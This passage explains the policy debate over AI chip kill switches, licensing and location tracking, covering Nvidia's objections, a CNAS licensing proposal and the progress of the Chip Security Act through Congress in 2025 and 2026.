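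### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia set out its opposition in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states could use them too. A control that can disable a chip is also a single point of failure for the hospitals and other services that depend on it. Nvidia also had sales to protect, because China's internet regulator had summoned it a few days earlier to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

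Reber rejected the comparison with phones, arguing that tools for finding or erasing a lost phone are optional and under the user's control. That is true, but an iPhone's owner can't turn off the signature check at start-up.

CNAS says it isn't asking for secret access to chips or the power to shut them down at will. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if a chip needs a current licence to do any work, whoever issues the licences effectively has an off switch. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make abuse harder, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose licence failed to arrive. For such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips fall back on a basic set of permitted uses.

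Congress has concentrated on tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

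Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives took a different view in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports Foster's account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. But by December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

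The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act appears to be another. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate, and *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that the package includes legislation from Cotton. On 7 December IANS reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package.

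Even if the Act passes, it will cover only a chip's location. A chip in a permitted country could comply with it while running a stolen or altered model.
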